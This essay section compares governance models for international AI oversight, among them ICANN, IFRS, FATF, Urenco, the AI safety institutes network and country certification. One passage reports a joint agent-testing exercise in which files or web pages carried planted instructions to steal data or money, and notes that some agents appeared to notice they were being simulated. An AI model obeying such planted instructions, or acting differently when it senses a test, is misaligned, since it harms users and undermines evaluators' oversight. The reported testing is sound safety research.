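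A company that wants to run a new internet domain ending must sign an agreement with ICANN. The company promises to pay fees, report data, accept audits and follow certain policies that ICANN adopts later. If the company seriously breaks the agreement, ICANN can end the contract and transfer the domain ending to another operator. Governments only advise ICANN, although its board needs a 60% vote to reject advice that all the governments agree on.

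ICANN has this power because a registry is of little use if computers can't find it. It has much less power over national endings such as .uk and .de, whose operators mostly have looser agreements with it or none. In late February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's endings from the root zone. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral and had no authority to impose sanctions.

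No nonprofit controls anything that every AI developer needs. A joint body with large data centres could copy ICANN by making safety tests a condition of using its computers, but the companies with the most capable models have their own computers or rent them elsewhere. Chip suppliers have more leverage over those companies, but the suppliers would probably use it for safety only if their home governments told them to, and the power would then come from national law.

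### The IFRS Foundation's standards

National law can also make a private body's rules binding. The IFRS Foundation, a nonprofit registered in Delaware with its main office in London, appoints a board of experts to write accounting standards. More than 140 jurisdictions require most of their listed companies to use these standards. Auditors check the accounts, and national regulators fine companies that break the standards, because the foundation cannot.

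Each jurisdiction decides how to adopt the standards. Since 2005 the EU has required its listed companies to use them in their group accounts, but the European Commission must first endorse each new standard. The United States lets foreign companies listed on its stock exchanges use the standards but has never adopted them for its own companies.

Governments can still pressure the experts. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the Commission threatened to change a rule on how banks valued their assets. The standards board skipped its usual consultation and relaxed the rule within days. The following year, the foundation created a monitoring board of public authorities, including the Commission and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, to approve the appointment of the foundation's trustees. This makes the foundation more accountable but also gives governments a formal way to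 influence it.

An AI body could write testing standards on the same model, and countries could adopt them one at a time. But countries would have to adopt updates much faster than the EU usually endorses accounting standards, or the tests would be out of date before they became law. Many companies want accounting standards because they help companies raise money abroad, but AI developers would have less reason to welcome a standard that could stop a profitable release.

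### The Financial Action Task Force's reviews

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on states, although it has no treaty. The G7 set it up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has 40 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards through FATF or its regional partners.

Experts from other countries review each country's laws, then visit to interview officials and banks. They judge whether the laws work in practice against 11 expected outcomes. FATF's members then discuss and adopt the experts' report. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a public "grey list" and agrees on a plan to fix them. The worst cases go on a separate "black list", and FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against them.

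The Financial Action Task Force's lists are effective because banks check customers from listed countries more closely or avoid them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when it is grey-listed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) says that many states that are not full members adopt the standards because they consider it in their own interest.

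Countries pass the laws FATF calls for more often than they enforce them, however. In 2022 FATF reported that 52% of the 120 countries it had assessed had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were applying them effectively. FATF also decides by consensus, which protects powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but other members blocked Ukraine's attempts to have Russia blacklisted.

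For AI, reviewers could ask whether a country's regulator can make developers report dangerous abilities and whether it has ever done so. They would not need to see model weights. But a poor review would have little effect on the United States or China, because other countries depend on American and Chinese AI more than the United States and China depend on other countries' approval.

### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

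Governments may want a treaty even when a company does the work, as with Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. The British and Dutch governments now each own a third of Urenco, and two German energy companies own the rest.

Urenco's managers run it as a commercial business, but a joint committee of the three governments supervises the sensitive parts. Each government has one vote, and all three must agree on decisions such as transferring centrifuge technology to another country. Under the treaty, Urenco may not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. Inspectors from Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its European plants.

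A shareholders' agreement could have settled Urenco's finances but not obliged three governments to protect one another's secrets, apply common security rules and refuse exports unless all of them agreed. The governments signed further treaties before Urenco's technology went to a plant in the United States and before a French company bought half of its centrifuge business.

The treaty did not keep the technology secret. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Model weights are even easier to copy than centrifuge designs. Urenco is a good precedent for allies that want to control a dangerous technology they own together, but a weaker one for inspecting a rival, because the three governments were supervising their own company.

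### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments already test AI models together without a treaty. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, established in November 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

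The new name is accurate, because the network develops testing methods and has no power over developers. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for independent evaluators, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and find out what a model can do at its best.

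The network held joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The February exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a third exercise, which tested AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). Every member except the United States took part in that one.

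In the part led by Singapore, researchers tested two unnamed models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained an instruction to steal data or money. An agent failed if it carried out any part of the fraud or theft, or if it refused an innocent task.

| | Average or range |
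|---|---|
| Tasks passed by the larger, closed model | 46% |
| Tasks passed by the smaller, open model | 23% |
| Cases where the larger AI judge disagreed with human assessors | 15–36%, depending on the language |
| Cases where the smaller AI judge disagreed with human assessors | 23–41%, depending on the language |

The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In one case, an agent received an order to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the task as harmless.

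The pass rates are low, but Seah and colleagues were mainly studying how to test agents. They ran each test only once, and some agents failed because the simulated tools malfunctioned. A few agents also appeared to notice that they were in a simulation. A regulator could not fairly ban a model on results like these. Giving the network treaty powers would not make its measurements more reliable, which is a good reason to improve the tests before deciding who may impose penalties.

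### Access that others can withdraw

The institutes also need access to models before release, and a voluntary arrangement lets the developer and its home government decide whether to grant it. The Trump administration had asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give AISI new models before release. It reversed this in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Belonging to the same network as Britain did not prevent the United States from making the request. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says its AI centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

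Testing inside the United States is voluntary too. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A law that required testing would give the US government a firmer right to see models early, but Britain would still depend on American permission.

Several leading companies have called for outside evaluators to work inside AI developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to choose evaluators they don't own or do other significant business with. It says that payment must not depend on the findings and that the evaluators should control what they publish. A contract could guarantee all of this, but the developer would still choose whether to sign it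 and whether to renew it after a critical report.

Governments are adding voluntary arrangements. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership in October 2026 to share information on the risks of frontier AI and explore coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Later that month, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that expert talks will follow, with no timetable. A voluntary pilot could start quickly, but developers may not report the incidents that would embarrass them most.

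### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most developed plan for stronger oversight without an inspection treaty. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country had adopted minimum safety rules and could enforce them. National regulators would oversee developers.

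Members would then ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. A country that wanted to trade would therefore have a reason to regulate its developers even if it had never promised to. Trager and colleagues say that this needs no special powers granted by treaty, and that the organisation could be a nonprofit like ICANN.

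The plan also helps protect secrets. An international inspector at a leading developer might learn how to build a similar model and take the knowledge home. Under certification, the developer's own government would do the detailed checks. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, which would cost less than each setting up its own technical agency.

Trager and colleagues suggest that countries license any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would perform that many operations in about a month. Such a run was large in 2023, but MacAskill's 2026 plan for an international AGI project sets its threshold 1,000 times higher. Whatever its legal form, the organisation should be able to change such thresholds without waiting for every member to ratify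 the change.

To make enforcement more reliable, the organisation could eventually refuse a certificate to any country that had not written the trade restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default unless a government acted to stop it. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could break down if a few large markets left.

The trade threat is also weakest against the United States, where it matters most because the country has most of the world's AI computing capacity. If the United States failed its review, members would have to ban models that many of their own companies use, and the United States could stop selling them chips. An import ban would do little about open models, which anyone can download. Members of the World Trade Organization would also have to justify the bans under its rules, so the plan would still have to comply with existing treaties.

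No government appears to have set up such an organisation, and WAICO's founding agreement gives it no comparable power. The closest developments concern testers and products. Singapore has introduced an accreditation programme for companies that test AI, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. Countries already recognise one another's accredited certifiers through international networks, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes extending these networks to AI. Developers could then save money by not repeating the same test in every country, but this would not reveal whether a government was enforcing its own rules.

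Military systems would also fall outside the body's oversight. Trager and colleagues deliberately limit their proposal to civilian AI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions in other countries' rules. A country could therefore earn a certificate while its armed forces trained a dangerous model in secret.

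### Whether rivals need a treaty

Supporters of starting without a treaty point out that contracts and national law can already cover most of the items in the table at the beginning of this section. A small group of countries could agree on tests, require them at home and recognise one another's results, and others could join later. Countries would also learn which tests worked before writing them into an agreement that is hard to amend.

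Those who want a treaty reply that this group would leave out the states whose systems worry it most. Huang argues in Völkerrechtsblog that technical bodies can recommend but not compel. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also recommends a treaty, though a conditional one. A treaty binds each state and usually sets out in advance what inspectors may see, which matters when neither side trusts the other.

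Under the New START arms control treaty, the United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 inspections of nuclear forces a year, which neither would probably have allowed under an ordinary contract. But the treaty could not preserve that access once relations broke down. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

Rivals have also accepted inspections on their territory without a treaty. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other countries promised to admit inspectors to check on military exercises. The promise was politically but not legally binding. Each country had to accept up to three inspections a year. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

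The Stockholm inspectors, however, were looking at troops and tanks, which are hard to hide and reveal few technical secrets. An AI inspector might have to examine a training run whose methods are worth billions of dollars. Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on, and that states will fear losing secrets and being deceived by other states. Those fears would also make a treaty harder to conclude. The IAEA's inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the usual model, verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons.

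The case for starting without a treaty is therefore strong for standards, joint tests and the regulation of companies in willing countries, but much weaker for checking what the United States and China do in their own data centres. The two governments might begin inspections on the basis of a political promise, but a government giving up a military advantage would probably want a treaty.

### Evidence that would help to decide

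Institutes could show how much voluntary testing can achieve by publishing which developers gave them unreleased models, how long before release, and whether a bad result led to a delay. If developers kept giving access after critical reports, and their home governments allowed it, contracts would seem sufficient for testing. Another request like the American one would be evidence against this.

It also matters whether countries can enforce their rules against foreign developers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on their joint investigations and official decisions about foreign AI providers. The most useful cases would involve a mid-sized country restricting a popular American or Chinese model. If the developer fixed the problem, that would support Trager and colleagues' reliance on market access. Their plan would look less promising if the developer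 withdrew from the country or its home government retaliated.

Inspections between rival states need a technical trial first, which two allied countries could run. They would agree on a limit for training runs, and one would secretly exceed it in some of its data centres. Inspectors from the other would try to find the violations without seeing the model weights or training methods. If they failed, there would be little point in a treaty, because most of its limits could not be enforced. If they succeeded, the United States and China might try a few reciprocal visits under a non-binding memorandum. The strongest evidence that a treaty is needed would be if the two countries refused those visits but accepted the same ones once both were legally bound.
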